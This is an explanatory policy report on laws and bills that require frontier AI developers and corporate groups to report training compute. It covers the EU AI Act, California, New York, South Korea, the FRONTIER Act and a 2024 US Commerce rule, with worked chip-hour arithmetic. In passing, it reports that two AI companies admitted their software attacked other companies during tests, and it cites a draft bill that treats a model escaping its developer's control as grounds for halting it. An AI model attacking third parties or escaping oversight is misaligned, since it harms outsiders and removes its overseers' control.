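# Mandatory reporting of compute by corporate groups that develop frontier AI

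## What is compute reporting, and what is it for?

Compute reporting is a legal duty on developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to tell a government how much computing power they use, or plan to use, to train their most capable models. Writers on the subject call these models and their developers "frontier" AI. The first such duty came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government of training above a set amount of computation. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also contains a notification duty, and American legislators have since written computation thresholds into state laws and federal bills.

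Frontier AI developers are often corporate groups, each made up of a parent company and the companies it controls. A reporting rule therefore has to specify how to add up a group's computing power and which company is responsible for the figure.

### Operations, rates and chips

"Compute" can mean either the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs for a task or the hardware capacity to perform them. The number of operations is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled; on that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion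 operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. A training run is a continuous or linked series of computations that sets or adjusts them. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a given model, under a stated rule for which operations count. Development compute is all the compute a developer uses for research and development, including experiments and abandoned runs. A computing cluster is a set of networked machines that can work together on one training run.

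The figure that recurs in American law is 10^26 FLOP, and it helps to turn it into chips and days. Take Nvidia's H100, a successor to the A100. Assume a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and assume that training gets 40% of the peak as useful work, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Both are round assumptions. Then:

- one chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour;
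- 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18), or about 69.4 million chip-hours;
- 100,000 chips working together finish in about 694 hours, or 29 days.

At 30% utilisation the same run would take 39 days, and at 50% it would take 23.

Multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price gives the cost of the run. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. At the March price, the run costs about $163 million. Amazon's cloud business lists short prepaid blocks at $5.97 per chip-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price the run would cost about $415 million, though a developer renting 100,000 chips would presumably negotiate. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at only $70 million, assuming a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they called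 optimistic. Their total implies about 39 million chip-hours, so they must also have assumed much better use of each chip. None of these totals includes staff or experiments. The estimates differ almost sixfold for the same number of operations, which is a fair reason for a legislator to prefer operations to dollars as a measure.

### Compute as a trigger and compute as a reported quantity

A law can use compute to determine who has to comply, and it can also require developers to disclose their compute. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two uses.

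The EU AI Act uses training compute mainly to trigger other duties. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Executive Order 14110 similarly required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule to implement this requirement.

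What triggers a reporting duty can be very different from what must be reported, as a bill on a related subject shows. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), H.R. 9183 would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts of electrical power to report environmental impacts. The power threshold only determines who must report.

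Requirements to report the amount of compute itself are less common. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites scholars who want developers and cloud companies to report how much they use at different stages of a model's life. The executive order came closest, with a separate duty for large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold for that duty as 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking. This threshold applies to a cluster's speed, whereas the 10^26 threshold applies to the total operations in a training run. A cluster that reaches 10^20 operations per second, which takes 100,000 H100s at the assumed peak, could complete a 10^26-operation run in about a month.

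If a developer reports only that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, the government cannot tell whether it exceeded that threshold slightly or a hundredfold. Most laws in force use compute mainly as a trigger for other obligations, so a government can have a compute threshold in law and still know little about how much compute anyone uses.

### What a government could do with reports

The most basic use of compute reporting is to show regulators who is training which models. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them. Announcements have since become a less reliable guide to what developers have built. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and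 colleagues (2026) describe developers that use highly capable models internally for AI research, with limited outside oversight. To keep track, a regulator needs the developer's name, the name of whoever controls the developer, notice before a training run begins and the expected number of operations. An estimate to the nearest power of ten would usually be enough.

Preparing evaluations before release depends mainly on dates. Government testers have to find specialists, arrange secure access and decide what to test for, and the training run in the worked example lasts only 29 days. They need the planned start and end dates of training, the date of first use (inside or outside the company), a rough idea of how much larger the model is than its predecessors, and a contact person. A precise compute figure that arrives after release doesn't help them prepare. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026)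 notes that pre-training, the long first phase of training on a broad mass of data, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations, so developers will probably know the dates early.

If the government is concerned about computing capacity being concentrated in a few groups, the regulator needs to know how many chips each group owns or rents, of what type, where, and for whose use. Totals for finished training runs don't show this, because the same 10^26 FLOP can come from 100,000 chips in a month or from 10,000 chips in most of a year. The regulator may also want to know how each group divides its compute among training, experiments, serving customers and its own internal use of models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking this division because a shift towards internal use could mean that AI systems are doing more of the research. It says that companies probably already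 track compute closely to control costs, and that the hard part would probably be sorting the uses into categories.

Reports could also help a government decide when to change its thresholds. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models as time passes. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. This is a case for lowering thresholds, but there is also a case for raising them if models of a given size turn out to be harmless or if falling prices bring small firms within scope. To choose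 between the two, a regulator needs compute figures over several years, including some from models below the threshold, and the corresponding evaluation results, not just a list of companies that crossed the threshold.

### Why compute, and how good a measure it is

Legislators chose compute partly because developers can measure it, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from hardware records. Another reason is that compute is a single number, unlike data quality or "capability".

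Developers also know a model's training compute in advance, because they reserve chips and budget before they start. Under the EU AI Act, providers are therefore expected to know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. A model's capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists.

The third property is that outsiders can check the figure, up to a point. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and anyone with the bill can repeat the arithmetic above. A developer that paid for 69.4 million H100-hours on a single run and reported 10^25 FLOP would have to explain why its chips ran at 4% of their peak. But a group that trains in its own data centres receives no outside bill, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing rule includes an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed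 every relevant run. There is also no agreed standard for what to count.

The main weakness is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler, who themselves favour compute thresholds, describe a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the link between compute and risk is weaker than any one of them. Improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers can also get better answers from the same trained model by using more operations each time it answers. Some dangerous models are also small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected towards toxic molecules. In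 under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. A threshold near 10^26 operations would not cover such a system.

How much this objection matters depends on how the law uses the compute figure. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties. They would use compute as a first filter, and closer tests to decide what a developer must do about risk. Reporting is about as light as duties get. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise that governments be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value. Models that the filter misses are a more serious problem, which reporting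 does not solve. The objection has little force when the purpose is to track capacity, because compute is then what the government wants to know about.

### Reports without powers

If a regulator receives compute reports but cannot demand tests, delay a release or penalise anyone, a developer can file on time and carry on as before. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, made a broader version of this point in 2026. Quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, she doubted that anyone would address the coming risks without "interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face". She was discussing how companies test models and fix problems, but a duty to report compute is open to the same objection.

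The usual reply is that visibility has to come before any other rule, because a law that requires safety tests above 10^26 FLOP can't be enforced if nobody in government can tell who has passed that threshold. Belfield sketches a sequence that starts with notice before training, later adds a compulsory risk assessment, and perhaps then requires prior approval. Heim and Koessler add that reporting puts some pressure on companies even without further powers behind it. The executive order did not require a company to red-team its model, but it did require the company to share the results of any red-teaming, and a company with nothing to share would have looked irresponsible.

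The reply is right about the order of steps, but it does not show that the later steps will follow. In the United States they remain proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would give the federal government that power. The developer Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if losses above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, were foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Compute figures could not prove that these conditions were met. The Department could use them only to decide which models to examine first. Different parties will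 control Congress and the White House from January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) leaves open which proposals can become law.

### Why corporate groups matter

So far this section has treated the developer as a single company, but a corporate group may spread the work over several. For example, a parent might have one subsidiary that owns the data centres, another that employs the researchers, a third that carries out the training and a fourth that sells the product. The data-centre company can count chip-hours but may not know which model they were used for. The researchers can calculate the number of operations from the model's design. The sales company knows the release date and may be the only one that a foreign regulator deals with. The parent may know little more than the budget. Each company could truthfully tell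 a regulator that it does not have all the information.

Groups have ordinary reasons to divide themselves up like this, such as finance, tax and liability, but the division can still keep training below a threshold it would otherwise cross. If two affiliates (companies under common control) each carry out 6 × 10^25 FLOP of linked training on one model, neither crosses a threshold of 10^26, although the model has taken 1.2 × 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions structuring and outsourcing as possible ways around a threshold, and notes a proposal to detect them by monitoring usage below it.

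The company that trains a model is not always the one that borrows the money or owns the chips, either. In 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy AI chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A regulator cannot tell from the borrower's name which company will own the chips or which will train on them. Some developers also rely on companies outside their group. Belfield writes of "compute partnerships", in which a developer trains with the help of a far larger technology company. Adding up a group's own compute would miss the partner's share unless the rule also counted rented chips. A legislature that wants one dependable number has to decide whose operations to count and name a reporting entity, the one company in the group that must file the report and answer for it.

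## What must developers report under the laws in force and the bills before Congress?

Of the laws now in force in Europe, the United States and South Korea, the EU AI Act most clearly requires developers to report compute. The laws of California and New York and the main federal bill require more documents, but these cover risks, incidents and ownership, and a developer can complete them without giving a compute figure.

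### The European notification procedure

The European duty falls on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer that puts the model on the European market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters. Under the working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions but can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is still excluded. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

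Article 51 of the Act sets out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. This definition would be hard to apply by itself, because a developer would have to compare an unfinished model with its competitors' best. Developers can avoid that comparison because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

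Crossing that threshold triggers Article 52, which requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". This is the text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

Those last words can bring the deadline forward to before training begins. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

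In the earlier example, a 10^26 FLOP run took 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips. That cluster passes 10^25 FLOP after about 69 hours. If the two weeks started then, the notice could arrive on day 17, with more than half of the training finished. If the developer instead completes its estimate 30 days before training starts, the notice is due at least 16 days before the start. A developer might delay the estimate to gain time, but a group that had already reserved the chips would struggle to argue that it did not yet know the run would pass 10^25 FLOP.

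The Act requires the notice to include "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition, which a developer could read as permission to write only "more than 10^25". The guidelines call for the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which shows the Commission how far above the threshold the model is. They also call for a description of how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations.

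The figure describes only one model, and it may turn out to be wrong because the developer may give it before the training run. The notification procedure in the guidelines has no step for correcting the figure if a run goes on longer than planned after the developer has notified it. Because the guidelines are not binding, a developer that refused to give a number could ask a court to decide whether the Act requires one. Developers send their notices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the office has practical guidance on how to do so.

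Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation, which they must give to the AI Office only on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation includes the computing resources used for training. The duty covers all general-purpose models, which in practice means those trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the notification threshold. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt on certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, which partly makes up for the missing correction step.

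### Contesting the classification

When notifying the European Commission, a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer. It expects actual or forecast results on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and strongly advises including details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. Safety measures do not count as an argument, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

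The developer's other duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must give the developer a hearing and access to the file. If it accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

The standard that the developer has to meet changes over time, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better case as its competitors train larger ones, although its duty to notify stays the same. The reported figure shows that the developer crossed the threshold, and it is also evidence in the dispute.

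If a developer fails to notify the Commission, it risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model once it learns that the model exists. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. A developer can request reassessment of such a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

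Finally, Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a current list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is publicly available, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article does not require the list to include training compute, and it sets no date for the first edition.

### What the Commission has published and requested

The Commission does not appear to have published this list, or any individual notification, by early December 2026. At a press briefing on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. But Cornelißen (2026), citing the German outlet heise, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU. A published list would have provided part of that information.

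Without a published list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has failed to notify or its notice has not been made public. The European Commission says on its help pages for the Act that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and discussed their risk practices with them. It calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. Notices for some models may not be due yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

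The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

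Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One dealt with security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other required more than 30 companies to supply detailed summaries of their training data and explain how they comply with copyright law. These companies had neither published such summaries nor joined the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but a later wire report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests.

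None of these accounts mentions compute. The AI Office may still have obtained compute figures, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documentation of compliance, which includes training compute. But the first formal requests seem to have been about copyright and security, with the size of training runs at most a side issue. The notification duty has applied since August 2025, but no public evidence shows how many developers have used the procedure or how good their figures are.

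### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places further duties on "large frontier developers", whose group revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

Developers must publish much of the information SB 53 requires on their own websites. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and publish a framework that explains how it manages such risks across its models.

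Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This summary is the closest SB 53 comes to tracking models before release. Officials may learn from it that a company is using a powerful model internally, but the law does not require it to include the compute used to develop the model or the compute consumed by internal use.

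Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026. The act's frameworks and transparency reports resemble those in SB 53, but its deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours. Its main addition is a requirement that large developers register by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying the company, its owners and its contacts. These statements will show who controls each developer, which California's filings do not reveal.

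Registration under the RAISE Act was due to begin in November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December, no completed registration appears to be public.

Illinois' SB 315 is the third state statute of this type. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill discussed below lists it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related law on frontier safety. SB 315 therefore probably imposes similar filing duties, but the listing does not establish any particular one.

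### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses compute as a trigger. The government set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP by decree, along with further conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. A developer that meets them must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way of dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The regular filing is about risk management, though the ministry may well see a compute figure when a developer disputes whether the law covers its system.

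### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive most of the filings.

The bill divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. (The sponsor's copy misprints this figure as 10 times 26, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan has the correct number.) A large frontier developer and its affiliates have also together spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. For a very large frontier developer,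 the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would have to cover the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside assessors. These requirements are close to California's and do not include training compute.

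The bill defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer would therefore need no transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details in the published report but would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. For a deployment under national-security confidentiality, the developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

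Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless they and the Under Secretary agreed on another reasonable schedule. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports.

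The quarterly summary would cover models that the transparency report misses. However, the bill requires a summary of "an assessment" without listing what the assessment must contain, so what the Under Secretary would learn depends on what the developer chose to assess. Two groups might send summaries of similar length even if one had devoted a tenth of its chips to internal AI research and the other half.

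**The disclosure statement.** The bill's strictest filing duty is registration. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file and had paid a fee. The requirement would begin one year after the bill became law or 90 days after the developer first qualified as large, whichever came later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, a developer that was already large would need its statement by 1 March 2028, and one that first qualified on 1 January 2028 would need it by 31 March 2028.

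The statement would contain the company's name and trading names, its main address and US offices, three contacts, and its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the group) is privately held, the statement must identify everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the past five years. If it is publicly traded, the statement need only identify owners of 50% or more. Many publicly traded companies have no such owner, so their statements would contain little information about ownership.

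The developer would renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transferred a frontier model or the information changed materially. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed. The list would not show which of their models were above the threshold, whereas the European list is to name models.

### Who would file little, and who would file a lot

The spending test exempts some frontier developers from some reporting requirements. At the March 2026 rental price in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $163 million, well below $1 billion. A company that had trained one such model and spent little on anything else would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register or send quarterly summaries. If it used the model only internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, and would have to file a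 report only if an incident occurred.

Every large developer would have to commission a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. That organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the developer would respond within 30 days.

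In an ordinary year, the Under Secretary would receive at least ten scheduled documents about a very large developer: one disclosure statement, four quarterly summaries, one audit report, two outside assessments and two responses. Each new model would add a transparency report. The bill does not require a compute figure in any of these documents. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress would not include one either, because the bill limits that report to anonymous, aggregated information about incidents.

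Besides requiring filings, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a verification organisation found such a risk at a very large developer, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A large developer below the top tier would not have to hire such an organisation. Its quarterly summary would rest on its own assessment, so if it underestimated a model, it would probably also send a reassuring summary.

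### The rewritten bill and Anthropic's draft

The July 2026 version of the bill may change before Congress votes on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require developers to make disclosures and undergo audits concerning recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models largely without people.

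The disclosure duty on self-improvement would be a natural place to report the share of compute that goes to companies' own internal use of AI, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends they track. Politico's description of the duty, as Lau and colleagues give it, does not mention this figure.

The original bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The rewrite would instead override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state might then still be able to require compute figures, because that duty would go further than the federal law. Under the original text, developers would have a good argument that federal law blocked such a requirement.

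The present Congress has little time left to pass either version. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Trahan or another member would have to reintroduce the Act. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the prospects of her version there, but a Republican president would still have to sign it.

No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, so neither chamber can act on it yet.

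### Does any American law collect a group's compute total?

The table compares the filings. "Unconfirmed" marks points on which there is no firm public basis for an answer.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | What the developer files | Compute figure in the filing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP for one model | Notification to the Commission; technical documentation on request | Yes, for each model |
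| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above a revenue threshold | Incident reports and risk summaries to the state; transparency reports and framework online | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California | Disclosure statement and incident reports to the state; transparency reports and framework online | No |
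| SB 315, Illinois | State statute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; probably similar | Unconfirmed |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions | Results of risk management, to the ministry | Not as a regular item |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Before the House; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties by group spending and revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports, quarterly summaries, disclosure statement, audits | No, unless a regulation adds it |
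| FRONTIER Act, rewritten | In preparation | Unconfirmed | Wider incident reports; disclosures on self-improvement | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

California and New York law do not require a corporate group to report its total compute, and neither does the FRONTIER Act as introduced. A developer has to know its compute to work out whether these measures cover it, but it does not have to include the number in anything it files. It is plausible but unproven that Illinois law does not require the total either.

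Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could require some developers to report compute without a new vote in Congress. When a very large developer responds to an outside assessment, it would have to include any additional information that the Under Secretary requires by regulation, which could include compute figures. The Under Secretary would have less room to add compute to the disclosure statement. The Under Secretary would prescribe the statement's "form and manner", but the bill itself lists what the statement must identify, and a developer could object that a compute total is a matter of substance. It would therefore be harder to require compute figures by regulation from large developers below the top tier.

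The bill does require a group to add up the AI development spending of all its affiliates over 36 months to determine its tier, and the result can change on the first day of any month. A compute total would need the same kind of bookkeeping across companies. But the group does not have to file the spending figure either. A group that has spent $1 billion files the same registration form as one that has spent $9 billion, so the Under Secretary learns only that the group has spent at least $1 billion.

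The European Commission collects compute figures for individual models rather than for corporate groups. A group that trains four separate models at 8 × 10^24 FLOP each has used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and has nothing to notify, while a group with a single model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission a figure. Adding up a group's notifications would also leave out most of the compute it uses for experiments and for serving customers. The Commission could try to obtain more through its power to request information, but, like California, it does not routinely receive a group's compute total.

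## What should a report contain, and when should it be due?

The most detailed design for a compute report is a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024, which never took effect. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys defence industries. Its proposal set filing dates, deadlines for answering officials' questions, and a procedure for companies with nothing new to report.

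### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

The rule would have implemented section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting requirements (Federal Register, 2023). The first applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights (the parameters that result from training), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming. The second required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

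The order also set thresholds for the Commerce Department to use until it wrote its own. They were 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already relied on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing the most capable models, whether those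 models were reliable and secure enough for defence use, and what an adversary might do with them.

BIS began collecting information before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release, calls this a pilot survey. Neither the press release nor the proposed rule gives the number of companies that answered.

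### How the BIS procedure would have worked

A company would have had to report conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 Gbit/s. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by choosing a different convention. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models above 10^23 operations.

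BIS's cluster trigger required three times the link speed of the one in the executive order, which would have excluded some slower networks, but it dropped the condition that the machines share a single data centre. A company could not have avoided reporting by splitting its chips between two neighbouring buildings if a fast enough network joined them.

The duty applied to "covered US persons", which included companies and individuals. Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to identify the triggering activities of the past quarter and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification, but could ask for more time.

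BIS's questions had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security of the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

This list did not expressly include the number of operations in a run. The list was only a minimum, so BIS could have asked for that number, but a company could have sent its first notice without it. For models, even this design used compute mainly to trigger reporting. The executive order expressly required only one compute figure, the capacity of each cluster.

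When its activity ended, a company that had filed a notice had to confirm on each filing date for the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. If it stopped filing early, BIS would know that a filing was missing. Under a rule that requires reports only of activity, BIS could not tell from the lack of a report whether a company was inactive or non-compliant.

### One run through the reporting calendar

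Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and a company planned to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 120,000 H100 chips. At the peak speed in the earlier examples, the cluster can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, so both triggers apply. At 40% utilisation, training takes 48 days. The company finishes its compute estimate on 1 June, takes delivery of the cluster on 20 August, trains the model from 1 September to 19 October, and releases it on 1 December.

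The company reports both the cluster and the run on 15 July, about seven weeks before training starts. If BIS sends its questions on 25 July, the answers are due on 24 August. If BIS finds a gap and notifies the company on 31 August, the company has until 14 September to fill it, by which time training has been running for two weeks.

The next notice is due on 15 October, four days before training ends. If BIS again takes ten days to send questions, the company can wait until 24 November to answer them. BIS might receive red-teaming results only a week before release. A third notice is due on 15 January 2026, because training continued into the last quarter of 2025. If the company does nothing else above the thresholds, it then confirms its inactivity seven times, from 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027.

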